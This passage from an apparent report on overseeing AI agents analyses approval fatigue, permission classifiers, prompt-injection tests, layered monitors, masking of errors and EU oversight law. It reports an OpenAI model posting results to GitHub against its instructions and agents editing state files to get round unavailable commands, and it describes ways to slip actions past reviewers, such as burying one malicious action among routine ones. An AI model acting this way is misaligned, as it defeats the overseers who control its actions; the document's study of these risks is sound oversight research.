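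Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a person spends five seconds on each prompt. With the catch rates from the study, catching one more dangerous action would take about 175,000 prompts and 240 hours, or about $14,600 at $60 an hour. Reviewing every command would be micromanagement unless the average dangerous command did more than that much damage.

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in coding so far. The post does not say whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, so some of the decline could come from differences between testers. For example, people who approve without reading may get through more prompts.

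Fatigue accounts for only part of the problem, because testers who had answered few prompts still approved about five dangerous commands in six. Regular breaks might keep the catch rate nearer to 17%, but would not raise it anywhere near 89%. The testers may have learned to click through such prompts in earlier work. Each session also contained only one planted dangerous command, and people tend to miss rare targets, as the luggage experiments found.

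### How far to trust the comparison

The study has several limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product and benefits if customers let its agents work for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. A programmer who could lose months of work might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was judging them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

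Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment. A reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%, so a catch rate alone cannot show who reviewed better. The 0.4% from March suggests that the classifier was not blocking everything, but it comes from an earlier version and a different set of actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the modes, so people who chose auto mode may have been doing less risky work. The mode could also have affected which sessions were flagged. The lack of random assignment also limits the claim that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes.

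Outside testers tried deliberate attacks. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier then missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks in that test, which makes the result better evidence that the changes helped.

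### What people are worth asking about

Users reject 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts a task. The agent may propose bad plans more often than bad commands, and a user who rejects a plan may only want a small change. Still, the difference suggests that people read the plans and have feedback on them.

To approve a command, the user has to judge whether a line of code is safe, and a classifier can often do that at least as well. Reviewing a plan means deciding whether it is what the user wants, which the user knows things about that the software doesn't. The advisers at Georgia State University seem to have helped their students for the same reason. One decision about a plan can also cover dozens of actions, so the user needs much less attention than if they approved each one separately.

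Approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A classifier can catch actions that depart from the plan, and the approved plan can help the classifier by specifying what the agent may do, which is what the classifier most often misjudged in March.

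### When the request is ambiguous

The commands in the August study were clearly dangerous. In the spring, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests where the danger was harder to judge, as reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their 128 requests made the user's aim clear but left some doubt about which things the agent could act on, how many, or how risky the setting was. The tasks were deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old files. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, another Claude model judged whether each action was authorised, and people verified its judgements.

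Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions. Combining the paper's percentages with the counts that Machine Heart reports gives this breakdown.

| Route | Unauthorised actions | Of these, blocked | Authorised actions | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the classifier | 91 | 27 (30%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| Edits to project files | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 27 (19%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

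On these requests, the classifier blocked about three in ten actions whether or not they were authorised, so it did no better than chance.

Auto mode seems to have responded more to signs of danger than to what the user had permitted. It missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request covered a single object and 78% when the request covered a broad group. The false alarm rate rose from 9% in low-risk settings to 35% in high-risk ones. This fits Anthropic's own finding that the classifier usually detects danger but misjudges what the user has consented to.

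The other 51 unauthorised actions never reached the classifier. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, the agent often edited the files that recorded the system's state, and auto mode allows edits inside the project without classifier review. Undoing an edit helps little if another program has already acted on it.

Ji and colleagues do not think their 81% contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic has also changed auto mode since their test. For instance, the classifier now receives information about unsaved work before a command that could discard it. Still, their results mean the 89% from August should not be applied to ambiguous requests.

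Nobody has tested people on the same requests. Users might do much better, since they know which branches they meant, or they might approve nearly everything, as the testers did. For now, the best-supported policy is to have the agent ask one specific question when the target is unclear, such as which of three named branches to delete.

### Showing the reviewer what a command does

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer cannot always judge a command from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command can remove a folder that the computer can regenerate in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

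Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container with no network access. It records which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and which connections it attempted. A reviewing model receives a short report of these effects. The changes stay if the model approves them; otherwise, the system restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, so a reviewer that blocked the harmless version had raised a false alarm.

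| Reviewer's information | Tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The reviewer prevented harm at least as well with predicted effects as with observed ones, but with predictions it remained so unsure that it blocked most of the matched harmless commands. Using observed effects nearly eliminated that problem. The raw record of a command was typically 62.5 kilobytes and the report 0.9 kilobytes, so the system would pass Simon's test that an information system should absorb more information than it produces. A review typically took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

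The comparison also included auto mode. On a separate set of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. The gap may not reflect the product customers use, because the classifier ran on another company's model and the two runs used different software around the agent. Wu and colleagues also replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper and kept everything else the same. The harm rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the 682 tasks, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the 102 with hidden tools.

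The method cannot undo anything that leaves the container, such as a message sent to a customer. A malicious program could also detect the container and act harmlessly until it is outside, and the tests included no attacker who adapted to Caper in this way. The tests do show that a supervisor choosing between a person and a classifier should also consider what information the reviewer gets, since neither can detect a hidden deletion just by reading a harmless-looking command.

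### A simulated reviewer who tires

Auto mode reduces the number of questions that reach a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the June 2026 paper whose argument about two guards appeared in the first chapter, used a simulation to find out how many questions would be best. It assumes that a reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

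where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to *C* requests, then loses two percentage points with each further one until the catch rate reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 60% at the 45th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

The simulation used 125 proposed actions. The paper's author, Emre Turan, had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or too dangerous to run. A model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen cut-off went to the simulated reviewer. Raising the cut-off tires the reviewer less but lets more dangerous actions through without review.

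| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating every action lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, while escalating only 64% of actions lets through 42%. Skipping the lowest-scoring actions saves the reviewer's attention for the rest.

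Someone could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by surrounding one malicious action with routine ones. In the simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that escalated 26% let no malicious actions through until there were about 100 routine ones.

Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, and says the benefit of escalating less follows from that assumption. The exact percentages also depend on an unusual set of actions, two-thirds of which were dangerous. A real reviewer might see hundreds of harmless requests for each dangerous one, which would make it much easier to find requests worth skipping.

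The August study suggests that the formula greatly overestimates how much reviewers catch. The formula's simulated reviewer starts with a catch rate of 100% and never falls below 20%, while the real testers started at about 17%. If people catch that little even when fresh, sending them fewer requests may save their time without making the system much safer.

The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from earlier work on learning to defer, the method from the previous chapter in which software estimates whether a person would do better on each case. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, models the person's accuracy as changing with the amount of work already done. Its simulated experts improve until they have done 2.5% to 10% of the workload, then decline. A 2024 method by Alves and colleagues limits how many cases each expert can take but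 assumes experts do not tire. Turan credits both and claims no new mechanism, only a way to measure the effect for coding agents.

### Replacing the reviewer or redesigning the review

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi objected to this trend, arguing that people review agents badly because developers have designed the review badly, and that working with agents gradually weakens the skills a reviewer needs ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage a closer look.

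Their remedy is to redesign the work around the reviewer's attention. Their long list of proposals includes these:

- The reviewer records an opinion before seeing what the agent recommends.
- At important moments, the program asks what assumption an approval rests on.
- The agent finishes a whole piece of work, and the reviewer then examines the changes together.
- The employer plants known errors, and gives reviewers who miss them a break or more training.
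- Reviewers rotate between tasks and regularly do some of the work without AI.
- The person who approves an action is not someone who benefits from its approval.

Mitchell and colleagues draw these ideas mainly from research on other kinds of automation, and their position paper reports no trial of the proposals on people who supervise coding agents. The August study compared the classifier directly with human review, but only under the existing prompts, which Mitchell and colleagues also consider inadequate. The classifier did better on obvious dangers, but the study does not show how well people would do with a better design.

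The review design would have to be much better for people to match the classifier on obvious dangers. They would have less to do if they supplemented it instead. If a redesigned review caught half of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, the total caught would rise from 937 with the classifier alone to 995, or 94.5%. Under the existing prompts, the combined total is 943. The most useful reviewers would be good at spotting what the classifier misses, even if they caught fewer dangerous commands overall.

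The main objection to adding effort to every prompt is the time it takes. Reading 1,000 prompts for five seconds each takes 83 minutes, and a question about assumptions could easily make each one take a minute. Users would probably switch off the checks, as many already have. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people tend to dislike systems that make them think harder. But if only eight of those 1,000 actions are irreversible, a person could spend two minutes on each of the eight and finish in 16 minutes. Software would have to pick out the eight, and any it missed would go through without that review.

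This combination draws on both sides and fits the list in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which includes automatic checks for anything that needs no human judgement and limits on what an agent may do without approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The remaining disagreement is mostly about routine commands, where the evidence favours the classifier, provided that someone keeps measuring what it misses.

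The argument about lost skills is harder to dismiss. Auto mode prompts the user after repeated blocks, when the agent is doing something unusual, and a user who has approved nothing for weeks may no longer understand the project well enough to answer. Bainbridge described the same problem among industrial operators in 1983. Bringing back the old prompts would not solve it, since people learn little from commands they approve without reading. Doing some of the programming by hand would give them more relevant practice but slow the work.

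An employer could test which arrangement works by repeating the August experiment on its own staff. While programmers work on their own projects, it could occasionally replace the text of a prompt with a dangerous command that never runs. It would randomly assign each programmer to either the existing prompts or a redesigned review of irreversible actions. Counting the harmless commands each group blocked would give the false-alarm rate that Anthropic's study lacked.

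## How AI companies monitor their own agents

The programmers in the previous chapter supervised agents on their own computers. AI companies also run agents internally, and some work alone for hours or days, far longer than anyone can watch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's experience with one such model, which had disproved a conjecture in geometry.

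During limited internal use, an OpenAI model sometimes did things its users had not authorised. In one case it was told to post some results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model posted the results there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Checking the model's actions afterwards could do very little, because nobody could make the results private again. Such incidents led OpenAI to pause access to the model and strengthen its monitoring before restoring limited access.

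### Reading the whole session

Many safety controls check one action at a time. They can fail in a long session, because a series of individually acceptable steps may lead to a result the user would have refused. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a project folder in the morning and publish the folder in the afternoon.

OpenAI's new monitor checks everything the model has done in the session so far for signs that the model is going beyond a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

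Research on failed agents supports looking at the whole session. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how many false alarms a monitor looking for such evidence would raise in successful runs.

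Rereading an agent's full record can take a lot of computation. Suppose a session has 500 steps and each adds 1,000 words to the record. A monitor that rereads the full record after every step reads about 125 million words. Rereading it every 50 steps cuts the total to 2.75 million, but a bad action then goes unread for about 25 steps on average. Reading a running summary instead would take less computation but might leave out an important detail. OpenAI does not say how often its monitor reads the record.

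To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. A supervisor estimating the loss from a miss should count what the command could have done, because a similar command may not time out.

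Like planted errors drawn from past mistakes, the replay says little about how well the monitor would catch new kinds of failure.

OpenAI chose to alert the user, who knows what the task was and can often tell quickly whether an action was reasonable. But the user also wants the work finished, and Claude Code's users approved more than 90% of its permission prompts. A separate team would have less reason to dismiss an alert too readily, but would need longer to understand the task. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. It doesn't report a false-alarm rate, the number of alerts or the staffing cost.

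### How false alarms determine the human workload

A company can reduce the cost of monitoring by arranging monitors in layers. A cheap monitor reads everything, a more expensive one reads what the first flags, and people read what is left. Claude Code's classifier uses the first two layers.

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, and 20 of those sessions contain a serious unauthorised action. These figures are invented.

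1. The cheap monitor flags 90% of the bad sessions and 1% of the good ones. That makes 18 bad sessions and about 1,000 good ones.
2. The expensive monitor passes on 90% of the flagged bad sessions and 5% of the flagged good ones, which leaves about 16 bad and 50 good.
3. People examine these 66 sessions at 15 minutes each, which takes about 17 hours, or the working day of two people.

If the cheap monitor costs one cent a session, the expensive one 50 cents and a reviewer $60 an hour, the arrangement costs about $2,500 a day. Running the expensive monitor on every session would cost $50,000 a day, plus the cost of reviewing its alerts. Sending the cheap monitor's flags straight to reviewers would cost about $16,000 a day.

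Reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms because good sessions are far more common than bad ones. In the next table, only the cheap monitor's false-alarm rate changes.

| False-alarm rate of the cheap monitor | Sessions people examine | Share with a real problem | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21 | 76% | 5 |
| 1% | 66 | 24% | 17 |
| 5% | 266 | 6% | 67 |

A false-alarm rate of 5% would require eight or nine full-time reviewers, and about 15 of every 16 sessions they opened would be harmless. They would be likely to start dismissing alerts unread. By comparison, if the false-alarm rate stayed at 1% and the number of bad sessions doubled to 40, the workload would rise only from 17 hours to 21.

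In general, if *N* is the number of sessions, *b* the share that are bad, *d*₁ and *d*₂ the two monitors' catch rates, *f*₁ and *f*₂ their false-alarm rates, and *t* the time a person needs per session, the human workload is

*N*·*t*·(*b·d*₁·*d*₂ + (1 − *b*)·*f*₁·*f*₂)

*f*₂ and *d*₂ refer only to the sessions that the first monitor flagged. When *b* is tiny, the second term dominates unless the product of the two false-alarm rates is tiny too. A company can lower *f*₁ by making the first monitor less sensitive, but that usually lowers *d*₁ as well.

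False alarms also delay the agents' work. If each session stops for an hour until a person responds, the 50 harmless sessions lose 50 hours in total. Pausing at the first monitor's flag would stop about 1,000 harmless sessions, though only for as long as the second monitor takes to read them. Pausing that early may be worthwhile for actions that nobody can undo.

The first monitor misses two of the 20 bad sessions and the second misses about two more, so even perfect reviewers would find only about 16. The two that the first monitor misses are among 99,000 sessions that nobody looks at again, except in a random audit like the one for low-risk mammograms.

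### What a person can do with an alert

Fifteen minutes may not be enough to work out what an agent did. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, cites a study in which a team of five agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. Reading it at 240 words a minute takes half an hour, which would double the human workload in the example.

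Passi and Singh distinguish three practices by when they happen. In post-hoc auditing, someone waits until the agent has finished and then reconstructs what it did. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent and stepping in while it works. Steering happens before the agent starts, and includes limiting which files it can reach and how much computing time it can use, and agreeing on a plan.

Auditing allows the most careful reading, and some mistakes can't be found without it. At a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance that fly was close to the average, so the result passed the automatic check, and the researchers found the mistake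 only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

Live monitoring requires the same understanding in much less time, so it depends heavily on what the screen shows. Passi and Singh recommend a few cues chosen for the task instead of a scrolling log. A researcher at the laboratory used a plot of a walking fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot takes seconds to read, but it misses some errors. If the agent shifts every label by one video frame, the plot still looks normal even though each label describes the wrong moment.

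Steering takes no attention while the agent runs, but the user has to foresee what might go wrong. OpenAI's users had not foreseen everything, since the model failed in ways that its earlier tests had missed. A company therefore can't rely on steering alone with a new model, though it can turn each failure it finds into a limit for the next run. Passi and Singh observed researchers at work, so their evidence illustrates these difficulties but doesn't measure how common they are.

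### Why equally accurate systems need different amounts of review

Agents can state how confident they are in their results, which helps decide which ones a person should see. Two systems mentioned in the first chapter had nearly the same accuracy, but one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* took that comparison from an experiment in *READY or Not* by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI.

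Researchers gave 16 systems 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. The oversight policy accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a person. The researchers chose each system's threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system and its reviewers together had to be right at least 76% of the time, with 95% statistical confidence.

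| System | Right without review | Sent to a person | Estimated share right after review | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | Yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |

(The first column of figures comes from the half of the cases used to choose thresholds, and the rest from the other half.)

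Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. Given one right and one wrong verdict at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing. Across the 16 systems, how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones was almost unrelated to accuracy. A hospital with 10,000 such cases and 20-minute reviews would need 320 fewer hours of staff time with Sonnet 5 than with GPT-5.4.

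The gap of ten percentage points is inexact because both systems ended up well above the 76% target and their reliability differed. A system that reports only a few different confidence levels has only a few possible thresholds, so it may have to send far more cases to people than the target requires. This happened to Qwen-3.7-Plus, which needed nearly twice as much review as MiniMax-M3 even though its confidence was a better guide. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets for this reason.

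GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate systems but failed because its estimate of 76.2% was too close to the target to rule out a true figure below it. Getting evidence that a system meets a standard takes more review than meeting the standard alone would require.

No person reviewed the cases in this experiment. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. Under it, the verdicts accepted without review were right about 84% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4. If reviewers were right only 70% of the time, overall accuracy would fall to about 80% for Sonnet 5 and 75% for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 would miss the target. A clinician who works through a case from scratch might well reach 90%, but one who mostly confirms the agent's verdict probably would not, since the agents were wrong on more than a quarter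 of cases.

### When corrections hide the system's own errors

A hospital that recorded only its final verdicts would see about 86% accuracy with Sonnet 5 and might conclude it could cut back on review. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking, because the reviewers' corrections hide how often the system is wrong.

In his example, the system is right 66.7% of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors. The share of output that is right is then

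66.7% + 33.3% × 0.70 = 90%

A manager who sees only the 90% may give the system more freedom and the reviewers less time. If reviewers then check a random half of the work, the output falls to 78%. If they stop, it falls to 66.7%. Azevedo therefore argues that a supervisor should decide how far to trust a system from its record before correction. (His 66.7% is a deliberately cautious score for a system that is really right 80% of the time, because his formula lets old evidence fade. The correction works the same way from any starting point.)

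Masking also delays the discovery that a system is getting worse. When reviewers fix 70% of errors, each percentage point of accuracy the system loses lowers output accuracy by only 0.3 points. If the system's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 50%, output accuracy would fall from 90% to 85%, which a manager could mistake for an ordinary bad month. If the reviewers worked harder and fixed 80% of errors, output accuracy would stay at 90% and the manager would see no change.

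The same arithmetic gives the least review that will meet a target. If the system is right a share *a* of the time, reviewers fix a share *c* of the errors they see, and the target is *Y*, then the share of work they must review is at least

(*Y* − *a*) / ((1 − *a*)·*c*)

With *a* = 55%, *c* = 65% and a target of 80%, reviewers have to check at least 85% of the work. Checking everything would raise the output to only 84%, so a target of 90% would require a better system or better reviewers. The formula assumes that reviewers pick work at random. A useful confidence score, like the ones in the hospital experiment, would reduce the share they have to check.

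It is hard to record how well a system performs before its errors are corrected, because the company usually learns of errors from the same reviewers who correct them. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, a system that is right 66.7% of the time will appear to be right 76.7% of the time in a log of their corrections. The company can adjust for this if it knows the catch rate, which it can estimate by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

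*Minimal Oversight* is a theory by a single independent researcher, Azevedo, who tested it only on simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow. His broader claims, including a formula for how long a system can run before someone needs to intervene, depend on those tests, though the arithmetic of masking does not.

Masking is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's results. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access to the model. But it had retrained the model and added the monitor at the same time, so the model may now attempt fewer unauthorised actions, or the monitor may stop more of them. Before relaxing the monitor, the company would need to count all attempts, including those the monitor stopped.

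## European law: human oversight in proportion to risk

OpenAI chose how closely to monitor its agents, but organisations in the European Union will have less freedom when their software helps decide who gets a loan, a job or medical care. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and an older data protection law restricts decisions in which no person has played a real part. Neither law specifies how many cases to check, so supervisors still have to work out how much checking is enough.

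### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For the bank's loan software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Article 14 sets out what the provider must do, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the people who oversee the system to:

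- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button

Automation bias is the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. It overlaps with automation complacency, which concerns how well people monitor a system. A recruiter can read an entire application and still show automation bias by accepting a wrong recommendation because the software made it.

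Article 14 doesn't require a person to review every decision. A bank could probably comply by reviewing a sample, if it could show that the sample was large enough for the risk.

The article sets an exact number only for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and they judge independently, both will confirm only 4%. If the second person copies the first, the figure stays at 20%, so the word "separately" matters. Requiring both to agree also means losing more true matches. If each person independently rejects 5% of true matches, almost 10% are lost.

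Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two people checking a match to be the person operating the system. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum if it considers two checks disproportionate. In these areas, a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation. Article 26 still provides some protection by barring police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match from recorded footage.

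### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A bank meets the monitoring duty by following the existing financial rules on internal governance.

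"Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, but the Act does not specify this. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. If a software company specified that a trained person must review every refused loan, the bank would still decide whether each reviewer handled 100 files a day or 400. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer would have nearly five minutes per file at the lower number and 72 seconds at the higher.

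### When the duties begin

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It sets these dates:

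| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The last row leaves a large gap, because a bank that installs loan software in November 2027 and never significantly changes the software's design could avoid the duties indefinitely.

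The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it weakened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The separate requirement to train the people who carry out oversight remains.

A deployer cannot avoid the high-risk category by having someone approve each decision. The Commission says in its draft guidelines of May 2026 that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026).

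### When a human decision counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

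These exceptions give the applicant some control over which cases a person reviews. This takes much less of the bank's attention than reviewing every case, but it skews the sample toward refusals, because people whom the software wrongly approved have no reason to complain. The bank would still need to look for wrongful approvals itself.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every instance. A narrower reading would have left the applicant with little protection, because the lender could not explain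 the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that an organisation can comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. They read the judgment to mean that a decision is automated if the automated result was decisive, even if a person had real power to depart from it.

This test is difficult to apply to accurate software. If a score is right 99% of the time, perfect reviewers will follow it 99% of the time, and reviewers who barely look will follow it about as often. A bank that wanted to prove its staff were independent might encourage needless overrides. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be better evidence of independence.

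### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A case from the United States shows how little a human decision can involve. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the treatment did not match the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not open the patients' files.

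At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. The doctors were qualified and had the authority to disagree, but nobody can judge a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the chance of catching an error must have been close to zero. In terms of the break-even rule, the check took very little of the doctors' time but had almost no value. It did put a doctor's name on each denial, which many states require when an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

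Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple matching tool without AI that sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said that nobody was denied care, since the reviews took place after treatment, but patients could still be left with the bill.

Patients sued in California that July. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but allowed others to proceed, including the claim that their health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. The judge did not decide whether Cigna had broken its obligations.

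A European insurer that worked this way would struggle to show that its denials were not automated under Article 22, which applies whether or not the software uses AI. The AI Act might not help its customers, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment for health insurance but does not mention claims handling.

### What makes oversight effective

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (September 2025) offers practical definitions that are not meant as legal interpretation. Oversight is "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the decisions instead of being a formality. It is "effective" if it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

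A supervisor can test whether oversight is effective by comparing results with and without the reviewer. On accuracy alone, the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment who used software that was 85% accurate would fail this test, because they were right only 74% of the time. But the definition doesn't count the attention a review takes, so a review that prevents ten errors is equally effective whether it takes one person or 50.

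Much of the paper describes assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of reviewers. One is that reviewers can change the outcome. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

The EDPS also cautions against assuming that software will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, since a system may detect great uncertainty and still carry on if nobody has given it a way to escalate. It recommends that systems recognise such cases and alert the reviewer, who needs enough time to respond, an indication of the system's confidence and an explanation of its result.

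The paper also discusses a risk assessment tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017. Officers made the final decision on each suspect but often followed the tool's recommendation. When reviewers rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS wants the deployer to assume that the system is operating on its own. This is a sensible default because a deployer who expects reviewers to catch mistakes may accept a worse system, then discover that the reviewers were approving whatever it recommended.

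### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone obeys them. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them, including the GDPR, restrict decisions made solely by automated means.

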